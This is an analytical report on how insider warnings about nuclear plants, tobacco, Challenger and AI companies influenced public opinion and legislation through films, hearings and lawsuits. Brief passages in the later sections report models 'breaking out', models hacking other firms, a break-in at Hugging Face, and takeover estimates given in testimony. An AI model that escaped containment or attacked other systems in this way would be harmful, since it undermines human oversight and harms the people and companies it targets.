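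The public's response to a warning probably depends partly on who gives it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, but 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing. A researcher who has given up shares to speak should be harder to dismiss as marketing a product, though people might suspect him of wanting attention.

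An experiment could test whether such warnings change public opinion and whether it matters that the author resigned. Five groups would read the same short warning, attributed to a researcher who had resigned, a researcher still at the company, its chief executive, a university scientist or no named author. A sixth group would read no warning. Participants would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and name the issues most important to them. The effect of defecting would be how much further the resigned researcher's warning moved people than the serving researcher's. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

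The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups, when about half the people in them hold the belief, researchers need roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each group. With six groups that comes to more than 9,000 people, over four times as many as Public First interviewed. A smaller study could easily miss a real effect.

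Even a large experiment would test only the effect of reading a paragraph on a screen, whereas Coxon's warning came with a week of interviews, endorsements and arguments. To measure how a real resignation affects opinion, researchers need to question the same people before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, less than two months before Coxon left. If it questioned them again, it could compare how views changed among people who had followed his story and people who had missed it. But those who follow AI news would also have heard more about the break-ins and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, so they might have become more worried even without his warning.

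Researchers could solve that problem by picking half of a panel at random and paying them to watch the next defector's interview. Suppose this raised the share who watched from 10 to 70 per cent, and the paid half ended up 3 percentage points more likely than the others to expect a catastrophe. The interview would then have changed the minds of 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 per cent, of the people who watched because of the payment. But the panel would have to be ready before the resignation. A week after Coxon's posts, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slowdown, so anyone who became more worried after that might have been responding to them.

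## Films about engineer and tobacco whistleblowers

Very few people probably read the testimony that the three General Electric engineers submitted to Congress in 1976. Three years later, a thriller they had advised on opened in more than 600 American cinemas. Films may have spread the insiders' warnings much further than testimony did, because they reach people who never follow a hearing. But the film-makers also changed those warnings, and there is little good evidence of what audiences learned from the films.

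### The engineers' part in The China Syndrome

In *The China Syndrome*, a television reporter played by Jane Fonda is visiting a nuclear plant in California when its reactor nearly melts down. The plant's supervisor, played by Jack Lemmon, then discovers that a contractor faked the X-rays of welds on a pump. His superiors ignore him, so he seizes the control room at gunpoint to tell the story on live television, and the police shoot him dead. The title comes from nuclear experts' joke that molten fuel might burn through the floor and continue towards China.

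After leaving General Electric, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh set up a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates. *N-Plant Gone Haywire* (Gillette, 1979) reports that the film's credits list them only under that name. But one character is a nuclear engineer called Greg Minor. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) recounts that he tells the reporter that she is "lucky to be alive" and that the same might be true of the rest of southern California.

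Krämer's *The Politics of Independence* traces the idea for the film to Mike Gray, a documentary film-maker who began the project in 1973 or 1974, before the engineers resigned. Fonda was separately planning a film about Karen Silkwood, a worker at a plutonium plant who died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. Columbia Pictures merged the two projects, which is why somebody in the finished film runs a car off the road to stop the supervisor's evidence from reaching a hearing. Lemmon, like the engineers, had campaigned for Proposition 15.

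Many of the film's technical details came from real incidents. Gillette matched the near-accident to one at the Dresden plant near Chicago in 1970, when a stuck pen on a recorder misled the operators about the water level. The faked X-rays resemble a case at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, whose owner paid a $12,000 fine in 1975 because a contractor's employee had falsified weld inspections. But Dresden was never in danger of a meltdown, and investigators found no weakness in Pilgrim's welds. By putting both faults in one plant, the film made them seem far more dangerous than they had been.

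According to Widescreenings' *'The China Syndrome' exposes the core of TV news clichés*, one of the three engineers told the *New York Times* that every aspect of the plot rested on "documentable actual or potential" events. The word "potential" greatly weakens that claim, since it covers almost anything that could physically happen to a reactor.

### The industry's attack

The nuclear industry began attacking *The China Syndrome* before it opened on 16 March 1979. Nader, a committed opponent of nuclear power, says in his column *How Did Atom Lobby let 'China Syndrome' Slip by the Censors?* that the industry's trade association sent reviewers letters condemning the film. General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a Barbara Walters television special because Fonda talked about the film on it. The Harvard Crimson's *'China Syndrome'* quotes the company's explanation that the film could "cause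 undue public concern". Michael Douglas, the producer, pointed out that General Electric had not seen the film.

Engineers who had seen the film made better objections. Eugene Cramer of Southern California Edison told Gillette that most reactors had more than one high-pressure emergency cooling system, so another would have started automatically while the first was under repair. He also estimated that a large meltdown would take at least 60 hours, leaving time to evacuate. Minor himself agreed that, in reality, somebody outside would have found a way to shut down the reactor during the hour that the supervisor held the control room.

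Gillette thought the film showed well what could go wrong but gave no sense of how likely it was. He cited a widely accepted but imprecise estimate that a given reactor had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of melting down and releasing harmful radiation. A thriller can hardly convey such odds, because it shows the audience only the reactor that fails.

About a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, the utility Carolina Power and Light published its own rebuttal in a newsletter, which The Sun reprinted in *Truth Is Stranger*. The utility argued that a real supervisor whose bosses ignored him could simply telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and could "even call collect." Robert Pollard had less confidence in the commission, and had resigned from it in protest at how it licensed plants.

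The company also said the operators in the film did not need to agonise over what to do, because the emergency systems would have started without them. But the operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and cut back the cooling, so the film, with its misleading gauge, was closer to the coming accident than the company's rebuttal. The film also resembled the engineers' complaints about control rooms and operator training.

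### Twelve days before Three Mile Island

The accident began on 28 March, twelve days after the film's release. The film was already a hit, as even Carolina Power and Light's newsletter acknowledged. Krämer describes how television and newspapers used its title, story and images to explain the events in Pennsylvania, while Columbia toned down its marketing to avoid seeming to exploit a crisis.

The film eventually earned about $52 million in the United States. At roughly $2.50 a ticket, that is about 20 million admissions in a country of 225 million people. More than nine in ten Americans therefore did not see it in theaters, and many of those who connected it with the accident must have known it mainly from the news.

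Weimberg (1981), in *The China Syndrome*, tried to separate the effects of the film and the accident by imagining them in a different order or one without the other. He argued that the film would have been just another thriller without the accident, and that the accident would have been distant news without the film. In his view, the film made people afraid and the accident proved them right. This is plausible, but he could not test it, and he assumed that together they had turned much of the public against nuclear power.

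The polls give his argument only limited support. According to *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards, but the lead recovered to 12 points by January 1980. The review cites no poll from the twelve days between the film's release and the accident, so its figures can't show how much of the initial drop was due to the film.

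Americans' views on whether existing nuclear plants were safe barely changed. In April 1979, 30 per cent called them "not so safe", 2 points more than the previous October. If the film and the accident both pushed opinion in the same direction, the film can have contributed at most 2 points.

Some writers have nevertheless credited the film with enormous influence. War Resisters League's *Classic Revisited* quotes a 2007 article by Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt, who wrote *Freakonomics*, which suggested that Fonda might bear some blame for global warming because the United States had kept building fossil-fuel plants instead of nuclear ones. But Gillette described the American nuclear industry as already four years into an economic slump when the film came out. The film therefore did not cause the slump, though it may have made recovery harder.

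### The Insider and its audience

Michael Mann's *The Insider*, with Russell Crowe as Jeffrey Wigand, opened in November 1999, a year after the cigarette makers settled with the states, so it cannot have contributed to the settlement. At most it could affect what people later thought of the companies and how they remembered Wigand.

The accuracy of *The Insider* was disputed from the start. California Healthline's *TOBACCO HOLLYWOOD* reports that Mike Wallace and Don Hewitt of *60 Minutes* objected, without having seen the film, to its account of how CBS held back Wigand's interview. Brown & Williamson objected most strongly to scenes in which Wigand receives a death threat and finds a bullet in his mailbox. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hollywood and Big Tobacco collide* reports that the company called them fiction and published an FBI search warrant showing that local agents suspected,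 but had not established, that Wigand planted the threats himself. The company also considered suing for libel and hired a polling firm to ask people leaving cinemas whether the film had lowered their opinion of it.

A more useful survey took place in Melbourne in early 2000, for the Anti-Cancer Council of Victoria. Researchers questioned 182 people going in to see *The Insider* and 141 going in to see *Erin Brockovich*, in which a law clerk takes on a company that has poisoned a town's water. *Erin Brockovich* was a good comparison because it also sets an underdog against a deceitful company but has nothing to do with tobacco. The researchers telephoned 266 of the viewers an average of 11 days after the film.

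| Question | Film | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ethical and honest is a tobacco executive? (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | *The Insider* | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| | *Erin Brockovich* | 1.78 | 1.90 |
| Will you be smoking this time next year? (1 = no chance, 7 = certain) | *The Insider* | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| | *Erin Brockovich* | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The film did not clearly change viewers' opinion of tobacco executives. The two audiences' opinions diverged slightly, but a difference that size would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the films had the same effect. Opinion also had little room to fall, because people already rated tobacco executives below politicians before watching.

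People who saw *The Insider* had a more negative view of the tobacco industry's business practices than people who saw another film, even after the researchers allowed for earlier opinions of tobacco executives. But which film people had seen explained only 5 per cent of the variation in their answers, and the researchers asked about those practices only after the film. People also chose which film to see, so *The Insider*'s audience may already have been more suspicious of the industry.

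More surprisingly, viewers of *The Insider* lowered their expectation of smoking in a year's time by about a third of a point compared with the other audience. Former smokers' ratings fell most, from 2.18 to 1.41, while current smokers' ratings fell only from 3.94 to 3.75. The table's smoking figures cover only people who answered within two weeks of seeing the film. When the researchers included answers given up to five weeks afterwards, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect may have faded or been weak all along, and the survey can't show which because the researchers questioned each person only once after the film.

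Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also miss part of a film's influence. In 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war that caused a national argument before it aired. Researchers who questioned people before and after the broadcast found that many attitudes had changed as much among non-viewers as among viewers. They suggested that the publicity itself had an effect. If so, General Electric and Brown & Williamson may have helped spread the messages of the films they attacked.

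### Challenger on screen

Dramas about Challenger came too late to affect the investigation. ABC broadcast one in 1990, and the BBC made another in 2013, with William Hurt as Richard Feynman. The BBC made Feynman the hero, which turned the story into a scientist's search for the cause, although Thiokol's engineers had named the likely cause the night before the launch.

The most effective drama in the case took place at a real televised hearing in February 1986, when Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, cooled it in a glass of iced water and showed that it did not spring back. In a few minutes, he made clear to viewers what Thiokol had failed to get across to NASA with 13 charts.

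### Films about AI companies

The main documentary about AI's dangers so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026) describes the film as the story of a father-to-be trying to understand the technology. Wikipedia's *The AI Doc* lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the interviewees, along with critics such as Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

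Altman comes across in *The AI Doc* as having nothing to hide. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that he calmly told the film-makers, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March," meaning the birth of a child. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found little new in the film, but thought it was mainly for people who do not follow the technology closely. Of 48 reviews, 90 per cent were positive, but there seems to be no study of whether the film changed what viewers believed.

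The first big drama about a leading AI company, Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, has not yet been released. Heath (2026), in *New 'Artificial' trailer*, gives its American release date as Christmas Day. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026) says the film centres on the leadership crisis of 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to remove him.

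That crisis was mostly about whether the board could trust Altman, and the directors never publicly cited a dangerous model. Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI's Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino's Artificial* (2026) calls the film a "biographical comedy drama" about who should control the company. Viewers could come away thinking much less of Altman without changing their view of the risk of extinction from AI, much as someone could distrust Brown & Williamson without learning anything about nicotine.

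Researchers have a better chance of measuring this film's effect than they had with Jacob Coxon's resignation, because they know its release date in advance. Offering free tickets to a randomly chosen half of a panel would remove the Melbourne study's biggest weakness.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests releasing realistic stories about AI before an accident happens, so that the public is readier to demand regulation when one does. *The China Syndrome* came out twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, but polls from 1979 do not show that it had this effect, and nobody could plan such timing.

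### A villain, a secret and a vindication

*The China Syndrome* turns a disputed judgement into a concealed fact, which makes a better story but changes the warning. In the film, a contractor has faked X-rays, the X-rays prove the fraud, and the supervisor is vindicated when the faulty pump breaks loose minutes after the police shoot him. The real engineers had no such villain, secret or vindication. Bridenbaugh only disagreed with his employer about a problem that the regulator already knew about.

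Filmmakers had to change less of Wigand's story, because Brown & Williamson really had kept its research secret. Those who dramatized the Challenger disaster also did not have to invent events to prove the engineers right, since viewers know from the first scene that the shuttle will be destroyed.

Among the AI cases, the OpenAI security e-mails would be the easiest to film accurately, because they supply both an ignored warning and the break-ins that followed. Coxon's warning would be much harder to film, because he did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. A screenwriter would also have to invent the catastrophe he fears, and the audience would learn nothing from watching it about how likely it is.

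## How hearings, commissions and lawsuits turned testimony into policy

A witness before a congressional committee, or a company that a state is suing, can face penalties for refusing to answer questions, whereas nobody has to respond to a film. How quickly insiders' testimony changed policy depended largely on who could compel answers, and from whom. NASA had redesigned its boosters within three years of the Challenger engineers' testimony, but Congress took 15 years after the 1994 tobacco disclosures to let a federal agency regulate cigarettes.

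### The Rogers Commission and the new joint

President Reagan created the Rogers Commission on 3 February 1986, six days after the accident, and gave it 120 days to report. He ordered federal agencies to supply whatever information it required. The commission could not itself subpoena a private company, but Thiokol depended on NASA for its largest contract, so it could hardly refuse to co-operate.

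Two disclosures in two days changed the inquiry. On 9 February the *New York Times* published memos by Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, who had warned the previous July that a seal "failure during launch would certainly be catastrophic". The next day the commission questioned NASA about the memos in a closed session, where Allan McDonald revealed that the engineers had objected to the launch. The memos showed that officials at NASA's headquarters had also heard of the danger.

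On 15 February the commission's chairman, William Rogers, announced that the decision to launch may have been flawed. He asked NASA to keep everyone who had taken part in the decision off the investigation. Until then, NASA had been investigating itself under an official in the chain of command for the launch. The engineers testified in public ten days later.

The commission reported on 6 June. It blamed the faulty joint for the accident and flawed decision-making for the launch, and made nine recommendations. Reagan ordered NASA to carry them out and to tell him within 30 days how it would do so. In October, a House committee that had held its own inquiry disagreed with part of the diagnosis. It thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions by people who knew about the joint, and that better communication would not have fixed it.

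NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. In the redesigned joint, a metal lip stopped the two sides from bending apart under pressure, a third O-ring sealed the lip, and a flap of bonded insulation replaced the putty. Heaters kept the joint at 75°F or above, 22 degrees warmer than the minimum Thiokol's engineers had asked for the night before the launch. An independent panel from the National Research Council oversaw the work. Reagan also took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which reduced the pressure to fly often.

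All this happened quickly because the government owned the shuttle. The president could order changes without asking Congress to pass a law or a court to find anyone liable, and NASA could ground its own fleet. AI insiders can't count on such a quick response, because private companies own the models.

### What had lapsed by 2003

NASA flew 110 more missions with the new joint and lost none to a booster seal. The reforms to the organisation did not hold up as well. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven crew members, because insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

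The board that investigated the accident found that NASA had never fully carried out one of the Rogers Commission's main recommendations, which was to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Schedule pressure had also returned. Managers had a deadline of February 2004 for a part of the space station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it.

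Engineers who suspected damage to Columbia's wing asked for military photographs of the shuttle in orbit, and managers turned them down. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA should have demanded proof that it was safe. Robert Lund had said almost the same about the Thiokol teleconference 17 years earlier. The commission had enough authority to change a piece of hardware permanently, but it disbanded after reporting, and no outside body was responsible for making NASA keep its other promises.

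### Waxman's hearings and the FDA's defeat

Henry Waxman's subcommittee could summon witnesses. At its hearing on 14 April 1994, members persuaded William Campbell of Philip Morris to release Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele from their confidentiality agreements, and both testified two weeks later. The Justice Department then investigated whether the seven tobacco executives who testified at the first hearing had committed perjury, but it charged none of them.

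Waxman's power depended on his party's majority. Republicans won the House that November, and in January 1995 Thomas Bliley took over the full committee. He represented Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had its largest cigarette plant, and he did not continue the investigation.

The Food and Drug Administration went ahead without Congress. In August 1996 it declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it, and issued rules to restrict advertising and sales to minors. The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency, although the majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country.

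The majority reasoned that the law required the FDA to remove unsafe drugs and devices from the market. The FDA had found that cigarettes were extremely dangerous, so if the law covered them, the agency would have to ban them. But since 1965 Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco that assumed companies would go on selling it. The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant the FDA to have authority over cigarettes. The dissenting justices answered that the law's definition of a drug plainly covered nicotine and that the agency could choose a milder remedy than a ban.

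The Supreme Court majority held that Congress had never given the FDA authority over cigarettes, so it did not need to decide whether David Kessler had been right about what the companies intended. The insiders' evidence of intent therefore did not help the agency. Proof that cigarettes were deadly even hurt the FDA's case, because it made it harder to explain why the agency would not have to ban them.

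### The states' lawsuits and Liggett's break with the industry

Smokers had been suing cigarette makers since the 1950s and had never collected any money. Jurors tended to think that smokers had accepted the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued with a different argument. He argued that the state, which had not accepted that risk, should recover what it had spent through Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer people, on treating illnesses caused by smoking.

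Moore filed the case eleven days after the stolen files reached Stanton Glantz, but lawyers in Mississippi had been working on the idea since the previous year. The disclosures therefore strengthened an existing case. Other states soon filed their own suits.

In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the others and settled with 22 states. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and that the industry had aimed its marketing at teenagers. It also agreed to hand over internal papers and let its staff testify against its rivals. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, had commercial reasons, since Liggett was in financial trouble and he hoped to merge it with a larger company. Whatever his motives, the admissions were useful to the states. When the heads of AI companies call for a slowdown, they offer an opinion that their rivals can ignore, not evidence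 like Liggett's.

Three months later the other companies offered $368.5 billion over 25 years and agreed to FDA regulation in return for limits on future lawsuits. The deal required an act of Congress, but the industry came to oppose the bill and advertised heavily against it, and the Senate dropped it in June 1998.

The states could still settle their own claims. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already done so for a total of roughly $40 billion. The other 46 states settled in November 1998 for about $206 billion. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and closed the research council that had grown out of the strategy Addison Yeaman discussed in 1963.

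Smokers bore much of the settlement's cost, because the largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put about 30 per cent of the settlement money into health care and less than 4 per cent into reducing smoking.

### The racketeering judgment and the statute of 2009

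The federal government filed its own lawsuit in 1999, under a law written to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. This was the fullest legal vindication the tobacco insiders received. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but an appeals court had already decided that the law did not allow this. Kessler could only order measures to prevent future deception, so she banned labels such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they fought until 2017.

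Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, in a bill sponsored by Waxman, by then chairman of the full committee. The law removed the Supreme Court's objection by forbidding the agency to ban cigarettes outright. Philip Morris supported it, while smaller rivals complained that the advertising restrictions would protect the market leader.

| Step | Date | Power behind it | Years after the files reached Glantz |
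|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on cigarettes, later struck down | August 1996 | An agency's claim to jurisdiction | 2 |
| Liggett's settlement with 22 states | March 1997 | State lawsuits | 3 |
| Settlement with 46 states | November 1998 | State lawsuits | 4½ |
| Racketeering judgment | August 2006 | Federal lawsuit | 12 |
| Statute giving the FDA authority | June 2009 | Congress | 15 |

The tobacco statute came 26 years after the withdrawal of DeNoble's paper in 1983 and almost 46 years after Yeaman's memo. Lawsuits had won binding changes from the companies about a decade earlier, but only because the states had costs they could prove and a court that would make the companies open their files. California passed its nuclear laws within four months of the General Electric resignations, but it did so under the threat of Proposition 15.

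### AI insiders before the Senate and the New York City Council

On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican, heard four critics who had worked in the AI industry. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that year, predicted that AI as capable as people might be only three years away. He also made the checkable claim that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

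The subcommittee could have sought OpenAI's security records to test this, but it does not appear to have issued a subpoena. Almost exactly two years later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

Jacob Coxon's most prominent hearing was on 5 October 2026, when all 51 members of the New York City Council met to examine the risks of AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) records 106 speakers over ten hours. Coxon came voluntarily, but *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that two other former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner (the latter from Google DeepMind), testified remotely under subpoena.

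The threat of a subpoena also persuaded most of the companies to attend. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she might compel them. Meta had agreed earlier. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away even after receiving a subpoena, and Menin said she would go to court.

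The witnesses made both forecasts and factual claims. Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon while its own senior policy staff were still reviewing terms he had proposed. Code-review logs and dated e-mails could confirm or refute these factual claims.

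Menin asked each company to estimate the chance of the worst case. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but it was more useful than she allowed, because Dwyer added that OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. A committee with subpoena power could ask to see that case in writing for the model OpenAI was then training.

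Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, quotes Menin saying that "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". This overstates their role, since the companies had described many of the dangers themselves. But her statement is good evidence that insiders influenced her decision to hold the hearing, which she had urged them to attend. The council was weighing ten bills, including proposals to let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances and to require outside checks before companies deploy certain systems in the city. A city can set conditions for systems used within its limits, but it has little control over how a company in California trains a model.

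### Bills that were under way before Coxon resigned

Several federal bills that people associate with Coxon are older than his warning. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published by early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed feature, which would have stopped states from enforcing some of their AI laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to 23 July, almost seven weeks before Coxon left Anthropic. The bill would have required the largest developers to accept independent audits and report serious incidents.

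*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that laws in California and New York already required a single incident but that the June draft did not. By adding this requirement, the July text moved closer to the state laws. The single-incident wording fits an accident like Challenger much better than a slow harm like smoking.

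OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably did more to advance the summer bills than any insider did. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the attack. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam cited the same incident when he asked for new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

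Politicians used Coxon's resignation to promote these existing proposals. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Trahan wrote of safety researchers resigning and models breaking out while companies raced ahead, before pointing to her existing bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### The bill that three senators did not sponsor

The strongest claim for Coxon's influence on Congress, that his posts united three senators behind one bill, is wrong. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) made the claim four days after the posts, naming Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune. Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, but they had no agreed bill to sponsor.

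The senators had almost certainly begun their talks before the resignation. Two days after it, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week, and negotiators rarely get that far in two days. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

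By the end of September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The committee could not act until after the November election. Coxon's huge audience had not been enough to settle a disagreement over how far the law should go. The House was no quicker, and by mid-September none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached a vote of the full House.

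### The proposals of November and December

Two stronger proposals appeared after the resignation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms. Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", but neither he nor Jacobs named an insider.

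Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His reasons can be traced a little more closely to September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published five days after Coxon's posts, he referred to that week's warnings and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. But he credited industry executives as well as experts, and wrote that he had been hearing about the danger to humanity for years.

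*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | First public | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
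| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, bill in July, later revised | No binding federal safety standards | Obernolte, who led the original, is not on the revised bill |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Reported by 10 September | Duty of care; overrides state laws | No agreed text by the end of September |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
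| MONITOR Act | 3 December | Government approval before each release | Introduced in the Senate |

The change in content since the summer may be better evidence of insiders' influence than the timing. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address pacing and self-improving AI. In July, employees of the leading companies had asked the government for tools to control the pace, and self-improving AI was Coxon's central fear. But the employees' bosses had asked for much the same, so the idea reached Congress from several sources at once.

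Advocates thought the insiders' warnings would help. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The letter gave the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as the two reasons to act. The incidents would have been a strong reason even without the accounts. Congress has not held a vote, so nobody can tell how many votes either has changed.

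None of the proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats then take control of Congress, but President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. If AI legislation took as long as tobacco legislation did after the 1994 disclosures, a law prompted by Coxon would arrive in 2041, more than a decade after the date by which he says his colleagues fear the worst.

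### The powers that exist for AI

Committees of Congress can already subpoena AI companies, and the change of control will decide who uses that power. It is easiest to use when someone alleges that a fact was concealed. In December, according to Hashim and colleagues, members of Congress were discussing subpoenas for the board of the chipmaker Nvidia over allegations that its chips had reached China through a customer. A forecast of extinction gives a committee much less to ask for than Saunders's claim about security or the e-mails warning OpenAI about monitoring, either of which would let it demand specific records.

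No federal regulator has clear authority from Congress over the most advanced models, although the government influences their release. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the Trump administration agreed in July. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This informal influence depends on companies' co-operation. A company that refused could argue, as the cigarette makers did against the FDA, that Congress had never granted the authority, and it might win. The three December proposals would grant that authority.

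Some plaintiffs also have injuries, though not from the danger that Coxon describes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company rushed the safety testing of the model he used. Hugging Face could cite a break-in as its injury. But a court cannot compensate anyone for an extinction that has not happened, and a judge would probably dismiss a claim based only on the fear of one.

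A lawsuit about a smaller harm could uncover evidence about a larger one. The states sued the cigarette makers over medical bills and obtained documents on addiction, public relations and smuggling. If the Raine case or a similar one reaches discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers could get records showing who shortened a safety test and who objected. But companies often settle such cases on the condition that the documents stay secret. The public can read the tobacco archive because Minnesota refused to settle on those terms.

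Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may create another group of plaintiffs, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. This is one reason companies list so many risks when they sell shares. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the sale should wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic warned that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. That warning would make it hard to sue the company for hiding the general danger. Investors would have a better case if they could show that it left out a specific incident or a failed test.

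## Legal threats, dossiers and retaliation against defectors

Congress and the courts can question only the insiders they know about, and companies have several ways to keep insiders quiet. Brown & Williamson used contracts, lawsuits and private detectives against Jeffrey Wigand. Morton Thiokol took work away from engineers who had testified about Challenger, and OpenAI put departing employees' shares at risk. All three companies eventually backed down, but only after outsiders found out what they were doing.

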